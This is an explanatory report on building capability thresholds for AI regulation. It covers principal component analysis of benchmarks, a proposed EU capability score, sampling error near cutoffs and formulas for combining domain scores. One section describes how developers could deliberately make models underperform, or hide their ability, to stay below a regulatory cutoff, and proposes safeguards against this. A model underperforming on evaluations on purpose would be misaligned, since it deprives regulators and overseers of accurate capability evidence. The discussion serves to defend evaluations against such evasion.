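A model with a high score is better at agentic tasks, in which it takes many actions by itself, and worse at vision and mathematics than its general level suggests. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Greg Burnham, who did the analysis, showed the pattern to a colleague, who recognised it as a description of Claude, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness".

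How Claude-like a model is has little to do with its overall strength. GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini are both among the five least Claude-like models. Ho and colleagues found a related pattern in the errors of the Epoch index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

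The second component differs between datasets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found several Claude models at one end of theirs and competition mathematics at the other. But in their data, coding and long documents were at the Claude end, and agentic web search was at the mathematics end. "Agentic ability" may cover skills that do not go together, or the difference may come from the choice of benchmarks. Either way, the evidence that models have different strengths and weaknesses is better than the evidence for any particular second dimension.

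For a composite threshold, this small component could matter more than its share of the variance suggests, because PCA ranks components by how much models differ along them, not by how much harm those differences could do. A regulator who saw only the index would treat two models with the same score alike, even if one was better at carrying out long tasks on a computer, an ability that plans with many stages depend on.

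Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. An index cutoff would therefore miss the biological specialist from the first section, just as the cutoff on an average did. A regulator could find some of these models by looking for tests on which a model does much better than its index score predicts, but only if someone has tested it in the relevant field.

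### One ability or many investments

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers fund improvements in all of them.

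AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

The two worlds would produce similar tables of scores, so a large first component is consistent with both. Removing the trend over time doesn't distinguish them either, because at any given date a rich developer can spend more than a poor one on every skill. Kearns' finding about size is just as ambiguous. A larger model may have more of a common ability, or the companies that can afford large models may also be able to afford training data for every field.

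Burnham sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without further investment. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if every skill improved together. But the specialised data might still be producing broad improvement.

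The answer affects what a regulator can infer from an index:

- In the deep world, harmless tests would be informative about dangerous skills that nobody had tested. A regulator could set a cutoff on mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and expect a model that crossed it to be stronger in virology too. A developer could hardly raise one dangerous skill far without raising the index.
- In the contingent world, the index would record where developers had spent their money. A company could train a model heavily in virology with little effect on an index made of maths and coding tests. If customers began to prefer specialised models, the agreement between tests would weaken and an old cutoff would lose much of its meaning.

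However, a composite threshold that tested the relevant jobs directly would work in both worlds. To replace a government's officials, a model must be able to do many jobs, whether those abilities have one cause or fifty. Testing a few convenient skills and assuming the model has the rest would not work in the contingent world.

Burnham suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual, using questions that no model has seen in training. If scores on it closely followed the general dimension, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Researchers may also notice new benchmarks mainly when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the set of benchmarks they study towards tests that break the pattern.

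A developer could test the two explanations more directly by training copies of one model further, each in a different field, and measuring how much the other fields improve. Broad gains would support the deep explanation, while gains only in the trained field would support the contingent one. The result might well lie in between and vary by field, in which case a regulator would want to know how much training in ordinary skills improves dangerous ones.

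### The objection to factor methods

The ADeLe Team, a research group that includes Lexin Zhou and José Hernández-Orallo, argues that these methods suit people better than AI models. Factor analysis finds how the members of a group differ, so an ability that every model has, or that none has, does not appear as a factor. Psychologists can study one group of people and apply the results to another because human abilities have a stable structure, but AI developers replace the population of models every few months. The team also says that psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests, while Epoch's analysis relied mostly on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

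The five-model example shows how much the choice can matter. Removing the vision test raises the first component's share from 74% to 95%, so the models seem to differ along almost a single dimension. Removing model A, the weakest, instead changes vision's weight on the first component from 0.46 to −0.36, because vision has a correlation of −0.26 with both maths and coding among the other four models. A model that improved at vision would then get a lower general score.

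Results from real datasets usually depend less on any single model than results from a table of five models do. Krakauer repeated his analysis with each model left out in turn. On four benchmarks, the weights barely changed. On five, the largest change came from removing DeepSeek V3, which turned the first component by 5.6 degrees (90 degrees would make it unrelated to the original). This supports the general ranking within one set of tests and models, but it doesn't address the ADeLe Team's worry about abilities that the tests leave out or that will first appear in the next generation of models.

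The same worry applies to the Epoch index. Its difficulty estimates and capability scores depend on one another and on which models and benchmarks are in the data, so adding a model or benchmark can change the scores of older models. The ADeLe Team notes that Anthropic discusses this limitation in its documentation for Claude Mythos. If a law used the index as a cutoff, a model's legal status could change even though the model itself had not.

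Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have "jagged" performance, with impressive results on some tasks and surprising failures on others. The ADeLe Team also thinks these two claims are inconsistent, but the first concerns differences between models, and the second concerns differences between tasks for a single model. Suppose every model is excellent at graduate-level science questions and poor at simple visual puzzles, and better models are slightly better at both. One component would describe the differences between models almost perfectly, yet each model would be extremely uneven. A dominant component is therefore evidence that models have similar profiles of strengths and weaknesses, but not that those profiles are even.

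A regulator can conclude from a high index score that a model is ahead of other models on the tests in the index, but not that it can do everything a person with similar results could. A threshold meant to detect when AI can replace people in a range of jobs would have to compare models with people in those jobs.

The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a task demands. This list stays the same when the set of models changes, but experts have to decide what goes on it.

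## How would the proposed EU capability score work?

Hobbhahn and two colleagues proposed a formula, based on principal component analysis, that a developer could apply to its own test results. A model that scored at least as high as a chosen reference model would count as having high-impact capabilities, which EU law currently presumes from training compute. Their study is one of the six in the Joint Research Centre's collection, so it is outside advice and not Commission policy. They addressed only how to measure capability and left open whether the score would be a suitable basis for classifying a model as a systemic risk.

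### Choosing the tests

An authority would first have to choose the tests, perhaps with the help of an expert group. The study suggests well-known benchmarks, such as those with more than 100 citations or that companies use to compare their leading models. Each test should measure general ability or a skill that the other tests don't cover. If developers are to test their own models, they need access to all the questions. As a rough guide, a test should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days.

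The authority should also drop any saturated test, meaning one on which the leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a test saturated when the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

These criteria can conflict. A test collects citations over several years, and in that time its questions can spread across the web and into training data. HumanEval had the most citations of the four tests in the demonstration (5,561 by July 2025), but the experts thought it might already have stopped distinguishing between the leading models by May. Their rule would still have kept it, because the three best results in their data were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. They would let the regulator lower the assumed ceiling if some of a test's official answers are wrong, and they suggest using hidden questions to check for memorisation.

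They proposed six tests and used four of them in the demonstration.

| Test | What it measures | In the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, with ten answer options | yes |
| GPQA-diamond | science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | yes |
| MATH-level-5 | the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | yes |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | yes |
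| SWE-bench Verified, 50 of its 500 tasks | fixing real software as an agent | no |
| MLE-bench, "lite" version | machine-learning engineering as an agent | no |

The demonstration therefore provides no evidence about agentic work. The experts consider at least one agentic test necessary, but adding one would require a new set of weights.

### From four results to one score

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four tests on 33 models, filled in a few missing results by statistical estimate, and applied PCA to the standardised table. The first component gave this formula, in which each result is a fraction between 0 and 1:

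score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The constant at the end is set so that a model with average results on every test scores zero. Here are the calculations for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

| | Weight | GPT-4o result | Weight × result | Mistral Large result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
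| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| Score from the printed formula | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |
| Published score | | | 0.993 | | 0.942 |

The small differences in the last two rows come from rounding in the printed weights.

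Once the results are standardised, the four tests contribute almost equally to the score, at between 23% and 26% each. Their weights differ because the models' scores vary more on some tests than on others. The formula implies a standard deviation of about 15 points on GPQA-diamond, which has the largest weight, and 20 to 24 points on the other tests, so a one-point lead on GPQA-diamond sets a model further apart.

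The study also offers a simpler version for a wider audience. It puts every test on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses a weighted average as the final score. The weights could come from PCA, which would make them about 0.25 each, or the authority could set them by how important it considers each test. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large is about a third of a point behind. Raising the weight for mathematics to 0.29 and lowering the other three equally would put Mistral Large ahead. An authority that set its own weights could therefore unintentionally decide a borderline case.

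### The reference model

The cutoff is the score of a model that the authority considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an arbitrary example, which put nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, in the high-impact class. They wrote that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Their table includes neither model, but it does include o1-preview, an early version of o1. With o1-preview as the reference model, two of the 33 would qualify.

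The choice of reference model therefore affects far more models than small changes in the weights do. PCA can't help make that choice, which the experts leave to the authority's judgement on law, policy and risk.

The score and the compute presumption can also give different results. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula, well above the legal threshold of 10^25. But the model scored only 0.523, below both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini (0.798). If GPT-4o were the official reference model, Meta would have a strong argument for rebutting the presumption.

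### Screening out weak models early

Running all six tests on every model would be needlessly expensive, so the study proposes three stages. The percentages are only illustrative.

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% needs no further tests.
2. The developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. A model that scores below 40% and 45% respectively needs no further tests.
3. The developer runs the remaining tests, including the costly agentic ones, and calculates the combined score.

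In the demonstration data, the first stage would release 19 of the 33 models. The wording of the second stage can be read two ways. It would release one more model if a model had to fail both tests, or three more if failing either were enough. The screening would save a lot of work, and all nine models that scored at least as high as GPT-4o would still reach the third stage.

However, the first stage could miss other capable models because, unlike the combined score, it doesn't let a strong result on one test make up for a weak one on another. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.525 overall, with 73.9% on MMLU-Pro. If it had scored 64% on that test and the same on the others, its combined score would have been about 2.27, still far above GPT-4o's. But the first stage would have excluded it, so its developer would never have calculated that score. A model trained mainly for mathematics and programming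 could plausibly have such uneven results. A lower first cutoff would miss fewer of these models but require more testing.

### Stability of the overall ranking

The first component accounts for 69% of the variance in the four tests, and the second for 18%. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first as general capability. To find out how much the ranking depends on the details, they altered the data and compared the new rankings with the original, using Kendall's tau:

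tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated ones average 0. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so tau can be converted into the number of pairs whose order changes between rankings.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Pairs that change places |
|---|---|---|
| One test removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Two tests removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |
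| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |

Removing models had even less effect. Tau averaged 0.98 when the experts removed 20 of the 33 models at random, and 0.81 when they removed 30. They concluded that the approach is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but called these checks preliminary.

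The checks support the overall ranking, but most of the 528 pairs are easy to order. Almost any reasonable mixture of tests would place o3-mini, the top model, above an old model such as Llama 2. A regulator needs to know which side of the cutoff each model is on, and models near the cutoff can change sides even when the overall ranking is stable.

The experts also cite research showing that machine-learning systems rank similarly on different benchmarks. That research compared image-recognition systems, so it is weaker evidence about language models. It too concerns rankings, not decisions about whether a model meets a cutoff.

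### Verdicts near the cutoff

Mistral Large ranked just below GPT-4o, so it is a good test of the robustness claim. The following calculations use the published figures but are not part of the study.

Mistral Large's score of 0.942 is 0.051 below the cutoff. Each percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds 0.0327 to the score, so Mistral Large would need about 1.6 more points on that test to reach the cutoff. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and the percentages imply that Mistral Large answered 83 correctly and GPT-4o 87. Four more correct answers would have put Mistral Large above the cutoff.

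A difference that small could easily be chance. The standard error of Mistral Large's result is:

√(0.419 × 0.581 ÷ 198) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

This is roughly how much the result would typically vary if testers used a different set of 198 similar questions. It is more than twice the 1.6 points that separate Mistral Large from the cutoff. The study recommends averaging three runs of GPQA-diamond, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but not the effect of which questions the test happens to contain. Because both models answered the same questions, some of that second effect cancels out when their scores are compared. But even if their answers had a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 3.5 points.

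HumanEval is also short, with 164 problems. Sampling error on these two tests gives the combined score a standard error of about 0.13, roughly two and a half times Mistral Large's distance from the cutoff. GPT-4o's score is just as uncertain. An identical copy of GPT-4o tested on new questions would score below 0.993 about half the time.

The study's noise test supports the same conclusion. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the noise they added as large, but the smallest amount, 2.5 points, is less than the sampling error on GPQA-diamond. Noise of that size on all four tests would put Mistral Large above GPT-4o about 39% of the time, even though tau for the whole ranking stays at 0.97.

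Changing the set of tests could also reverse the result. Mistral Large did better than GPT-4o in mathematics and worse on the other three tests. Dropping any one of those three would put Mistral Large ahead if the remaining weights stayed fixed. Recalculating the weights might undo some of these reversals, since Mistral Large's narrowest lead would be only 0.014.

Kearns makes a related criticism of Ruan and colleagues' method, which the proposal adopts. PCA has no separate term for measurement error, so it treats chance variation in a score as a difference in ability. Kearns argues that the resulting capability estimates fit the chosen benchmarks too closely and are hard to interpret. Hobbhahn and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has fully shown what their component means, and call for further tests that remove parts of the method one at a time.

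A regulator could handle the uncertainty by treating scores close to the cutoff as undecided. A band of 0.25 on either side would cover three models besides GPT-4o: Qwen2.5-72B above it, and Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini below. Longer tests or repeated tests with new questions could settle those cases. That would be manageable if crossing the cutoff led only to closer examination, but harder to defend if a developer faced heavy duties because of four questions.

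### When a strong model fails the test

DeepSeek-R1 scored −2.658 and came 31st of the 33 models, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, scored 1.827 and came fifth. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and in the demonstration it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. A regulator who relied on the score would have classed R1 as weak because the test set-up failed to elicit its capabilities. This false negative is a much larger error than the sampling error at the cutoff.

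R1's score of 7.1% on GPQA-diamond was a warning sign, since guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Under the staged screening, evaluators could have missed it, because R1's 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended testing before anyone ran GPQA-diamond.

R1 was probably not the only failure. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but 1.5% on GPQA-diamond. In all, five of the 33 models did worse than guessing on at least one of the two multiple-choice tests. Llama 2 7B has a suspiciously high score of 73.3% on MATH-level-5, compared with GPT-4o's 47.6%, but scored only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro.

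Hobbhahn and colleagues state that the demonstration has many known failures and that a real version would need much more rigour. The faulty results also affected the averages and weights in the formula, so an authority would have to recalculate them from clean data.

The proposed testing instructions would prevent some of these problems. For the four demonstration tests, a model should reason step by step without seeing worked examples, at the same randomness setting each time. MMLU-Pro needs one run and the others need three each. The authority could also supply ready-made code in Inspect, an open-source testing framework. But the listed settings don't include a token limit, the setting that caused the problem with R1. Testers could also rerun any test that produces many unfinished answers or a score below chance.

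The requirements for the agentic tests are deliberately modest. A model would get a command line, a way to run Python code and a tool for editing files. The experts argue that the set-up doesn't need to draw out a model's best performance, because the score only compares models with one another. That works if the set-up holds every model back by about the same amount. But R1 shows that a set-up can hold one kind of model back far more than the rest, which changes the comparison.

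### Deliberate underperformance

A developer that wants to avoid the heavier duties has a reason to score badly. It could train a model to be worse at one of the tests, or run the test in a way that hides what the model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Developers may not train a model on the test questions, whether to raise its score or to lower it. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
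- If the authority gets a substantially better result with the methods the developer said it used, the authority's result takes precedence.
- Customers also see these benchmarks, so a developer that scores badly on purpose harms its own reputation.

The second safeguard is the strongest because it doesn't depend on detecting intent. However, it requires an authority that has access to the model and enough staff to run the tests. It also works only against poor testing. If a developer has trained a model to do badly on the questions, the authority may get the same low result, so the study also suggests hidden test questions.

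Reputation is a weaker deterrent near the cutoff, where a small drop in performance is enough to fall below it. Qwen2.5-72B could have dropped below GPT-4o's score by losing about 3.5 points on GPQA-diamond, and few customers would care about that. The staged screening makes avoidance even easier. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 1.337, well above the cutoff, but its 68.4% on MMLU-Pro was only 3.4 points above the first-stage limit. A slightly lower result on that test would have exempted it from the rest. The authority could discourage this by running the full set of tests on a random sample of the models excused from the later tests.

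The experts thought developers were unlikely to hide a model's ability on the question-and-answer tests, because the instructions are detailed. Without a rule on token limits, though, a developer could follow every written instruction and still cut off a reasoning model before it answers. Hiding ability is easier on agentic tests, as the study acknowledges, because their results depend heavily on the tools and instructions the model is given.

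### Updates every six months

The study recommends reviewing the tests, the cutoff and the testing instructions every six months. Newer tests would replace saturated ones. The authority would also move the cutoff to between the weakest model in the "most advanced" group and the strongest model outside it. As the frontier advanced, the cutoff would rise and some models would lose their high-impact status.

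This procedure requires the authority to decide which models are the most advanced before it can set a cutoff that identifies them. The formula can then apply that decision consistently to new models. Each new set of tests would also change the scale, so a score of 0.99 in one edition would not mean the same as 0.99 in the next. To keep the editions comparable, the authority would have to run the new tests on some of the older models.

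Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the score can be only as general as the tests and models behind it. Mathematics tests alone would not cover the full range of abilities, and coding tests would not help assess biological capabilities. They add that the models available for the analysis change quickly, which can make the components unstable. They therefore want any policy using the score to let the authority replace it when a better method appears.

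### Official response

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the score or published a formal reply to it. When the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced the collection of six studies, it said only that it expected the findings to inform continuing policy work under the AI Act.

The information site artificialintelligenceact.eu has urged the Commission to explore thresholds based on capability as well as compute. It cites estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years, compared with a handful when the law passed. The site also asks for a quick and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption, and a common benchmark score could help with that.

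The Commission gave the criteria for systemic risk low priority for 2026, although LexisNexis noted that it could still adopt them that year. The score has no legal force of its own, but a provider can already submit results from the same benchmarks when it contests the compute presumption.

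## How should strengths and weaknesses across domains be combined?

An aggregation rule is a formula or logical test that combines several domain scores into one score or verdict. It is compensatory if strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. The proposed EU score is compensatory because it is a weighted sum, so a model can offset weak mathematics with strong programming. Other formulas would classify some models differently. Whether a regulator should want a compensatory rule depends on how the harm would occur.

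### Two models under every rule

Suppose testers score two models from 0 to 1 in four domains. Model A scores 0.7 in all four. Model B scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Rule | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | highest score | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Arithmetic mean | sum ÷ 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | fourth root of the product | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Harmonic mean | 4 ÷ sum of (1 ÷ score) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
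| Minimum | lowest score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Domains at 0.8 or above | count | 0 | 3 |
| Domains at 0.6 or above | count | 4 | 3 |

Model A scores 0.70 under the first five rules, whatever the weights, because its four results are identical. The choice between these rules therefore affects only models with uneven results, by determining which of them cross the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.65, the maximum and the arithmetic mean flag both models, while the geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum flag only A.

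The result of a counting rule can depend on both the score and the number of domains a regulator chooses. Requiring a score of at least 0.8 in three domains flags only B, while requiring at least 0.6 in all four flags only A.

### The theory of harm behind each rule

Taking the maximum score suits harms that require only one ability. If one of B's scores of 0.95 is for designing pathogens, its 0.1 in another field does little to reduce the risk. This rule is equivalent to applying the same threshold to each domain separately.

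The arithmetic mean fits harms that add up independently. If a criminal runs four unrelated frauds, and each earns money in proportion to the model's skill in a different domain, Models A and B would bring in the same total. Failure in one fraud doesn't affect the others, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another.

The geometric mean suits the case that motivates composite thresholds, in which a plan requires a chain of tasks. If the scores are chances of success and a plan needs one success in each of the four domains, model A completes the plan 24% of the time and model B 7%. The geometric mean is the fourth root of that chance, so it always ranks models in the same order as their chances of completing the plan.

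If the planner can retry each stage until it works, the harmonic mean fits better. A stage with a success rate of p takes 1 ÷ p attempts on average, so A needs about 5.7 attempts for the whole plan and B about 13.4, ten of them at its worst stage. The harmonic mean is the number of stages divided by the total number of attempts. Both models eventually succeed with unlimited retries, so it measures how efficiently they finish.

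The minimum fits work that must pass through every domain. Suppose an automated ministry sends each case past four desks, and each score is the number of cases a desk can handle per minute. The ministry can finish cases only as fast as its slowest desk, so B's ministry would work at a seventh of the speed of A's. Of all these scenarios, this one is closest to the worry about AI replacing officials and soldiers.

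Counting a system's strong domains makes sense when someone else can cover its weak ones. If a human partner who succeeds 90% of the time takes over the fourth stage of the plan, B's chance of completing the plan rises from 7% to 65%, while A's rises only from 24% to 31%. The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and the minimum rank B below A because they don't account for help in B's weak domain.

For a safety threshold, this makes the stricter averages lenient. Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to an authority that wants to be more cautious about calling a model general-purpose, which means applying the label to fewer models. A regulator who fears missing a dangerous model wants to apply it to more. Developers could also exploit a strict average by lowering a model's worst score. Reducing B's from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower its geometric mean from 0.52 to 0.29 without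 weakening its three strong domains.

A regulator could use two rules, flagging a model if it scores at least 0.9 in any domain or at least 0.6 in every domain. This would catch B for its depth and A for its breadth. It would miss a model that scores 0.85 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth, even though such a model could be very useful to someone who can do the work in the fourth domain themselves.

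### The Human Development Index

The choice of formula also arises in older composite measures, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines a country's life expectancy, education and income per person. Until 2010 the index was an arithmetic mean of three component scores. The UN Development Programme then switched to a geometric mean to make it harder for a country to offset a poor result in one component with a good result in another.

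The geometric mean still allows compensation, but how much a gain in one domain offsets a loss in another depends on a country's or model's starting scores, because the formula responds to percentage changes. If B's worst score rises by 2 points, from 0.10 to 0.12, that 20% gain is enough to cancel a 16-point fall in one of its best domains, from 0.95 to 0.79.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected to this feature in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He showed that the new formula had greatly reduced the implicit value of a longer life in poor countries compared with rich ones. A poor country's index could rise with only a little economic growth, even while its health system was collapsing. Ravallion thought that a different formula could have limited compensation without producing such trade-offs, and he wanted the trade-offs stated openly.

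A composite threshold for AI would have the same problem. If B improved from 0.8 to a perfect 1.0 in its third domain while its worst score fell from 0.10 to 0.08, its geometric mean would stay the same. If the third domain were cyber offence, a regulator who watched only the combined score would miss the improvement.

### Four domains out of fourteen

An aggregation rule can only combine the domains that someone has chosen to test. Burden and colleagues started with 14 cognitive abilities, from a list that other researchers had adapted to AI from studies of human intelligence. To reduce the burden on developers, they kept the four that they considered most relevant to whether a model is general-purpose:

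- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They acknowledge that a different selection may be defensible.

They also reject the usual practice of averaging percentages from different benchmarks, because the benchmarks vary in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. They recommend the ADeLe Team's method, Annotated Demand Levels, which works in three steps:

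1. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each test question demands of each ability. One question might take little searching but a lot of logical reasoning. The ADeLe collection contains more than 16,000 rated questions.
2. Testers run the model on the questions and group them by how much they demand of one ability. They leave out any question that demands more of another ability, since a model might fail it for the wrong reason.
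3. The model's score for the ability is the demand level at which it answers correctly half the time.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. The ratings helped them predict whether a model would answer a new question correctly, even on benchmarks left out of the predictor's training data. This is some evidence that the levels measure real abilities. The scores also aren't capped at 100%, so harder questions can extend the scale as models improve.

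Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the levels against people, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Confirming level 5 directly would take roughly 100,000 volunteers, so they suggest testing people on moderately hard questions and extrapolating. The result would depend on whether the volunteers were experts or members of the public.

Such a scale partly determines how averaging combines strengths and weaknesses. A model at level 2 in one domain (one in 100 people) and level 4 in another (one in 10,000) has an average level of 3 (one in 1,000), which corresponds to the geometric mean of the two rarities. An arithmetic mean on one scale can therefore be a geometric mean on another, so a regulator needs to know what the scores represent to judge how strict a formula is.

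### Results for existing models

Burden and colleagues calculated three averages for 15 models. These seven include two small models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 billion parameters | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
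| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

With any of the three averages, eight of the 15 models reach a cutoff of 3.5, four reach 4.0 and only o1 reaches 4.5. Burden and colleagues therefore conclude that the cutoff has much more influence than the formula, and they consider the arithmetic mean reasonable because it is the simplest.

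They decline to set that cutoff, although they write that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well. They cite GPT-4o as a model that a cutoff of 4.0 would include, but in their table it scores just below that.

The three averages agree because the models are about equally good in all four domains. The ten abilities left out include navigation and sensorimotor interaction (sensing and moving in the physical world). A text-only model would do very badly at some of these ten, so including them would make the averages differ widely. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference for these four domains, but it may matter for a broader set.

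The procedure also combines results in some less visible ways. If a model handles both text and speech, only the better of its two results counts. When Burden and colleagues tested counting rules, they split comprehension and reasoning into two parts each and counted six scores, so a model could gain two passes for reasoning well but only one for searching well. They suggest requiring passes in three of the four domains, since even the best models have occasional blind spots.

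### Do these domains bear on dangerous breadth?

The omitted abilities include planning and acting over several steps, communicating, understanding other people, and judging one's own confidence. A system that replaced a ministry's staff or carried out a long attack would depend heavily on all of these. Burden and colleagues were trying to measure only whether a model is general-purpose under the AI Act, not whether it could do such things.

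DeepSeek's distilled model with 14 billion parameters reaches 4.0, and GPT-4o doesn't. The small model learned from a reasoning model, and reasoning is much of what these four domains test. The scores don't show which model would be better at negotiating with a supplier or running a project for a month.

A low score would still be informative, because a model that can't follow a written document couldn't run an office. The four domains can therefore help rule out dangerous breadth but can't establish it. An authority that wanted evidence of it could start by restoring planning and social understanding from the original list of 14. It would also need longer tasks than the single questions in the ADeLe collection.

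### Measuring progress towards AGI

Researchers who try to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) must also choose domains and a formula for combining results across them. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" avoids part of this choice by reporting performance and generality separately. A system's performance level depends on the percentile it reaches, and no level creates an obligation.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reduce everything to one percentage. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities, and each domain contributes up to 10 points. Converted to percentages of full marks, the published results are:

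| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
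| AGI score | 27% | 57% |

These results are well behind the current frontier, but researchers still rely on them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), for example, takes its scores for a frontier model from the same table.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score could mislead. A system with an AGI score of 90% but a zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores. They also write that the AGI score does not directly predict automation.

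"A Definition of AGI" defines dangerous systems separately and says that some of them could arrive before AGI. "Pandemic AI" can create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, which a domain threshold would address. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. The fear that rulers could do without soldiers and officials is about something closer to Replacement AI than to a system with a high AGI score.

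### When one score is zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an arithmetic mean lets a system appear general while it fails completely in an essential domain. He applies a family of averages to the same results:

M(p) = (average of each score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum. Fourati's summary score is the average of M(p) over all values of p between −1 and 1. By this measure, Model A still scores 0.70 and Model B about 0.51.

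GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. Fourati points out that these figures are closer to the models' results on some very hard reasoning benchmarks than the AGI scores are. GPT-5, for example, scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. This is weak support, because percentages on different benchmarks have no fixed relation to each other, and harder questions would have changed how closely the figures matched.

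The zero for storing memories causes a more basic difficulty, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would give about 39%. The replacement value is arbitrary, and a regulator who used the geometric mean would have to defend their choice of it.

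Fourati also notes that every domain score is a sum of scores on smaller tests. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, half marks for induction and none for adapting to unstated rules. A weighted geometric mean of the same results is 19%. An authority that adopts a strict rule for combining domains must also decide whether to apply it within each domain.

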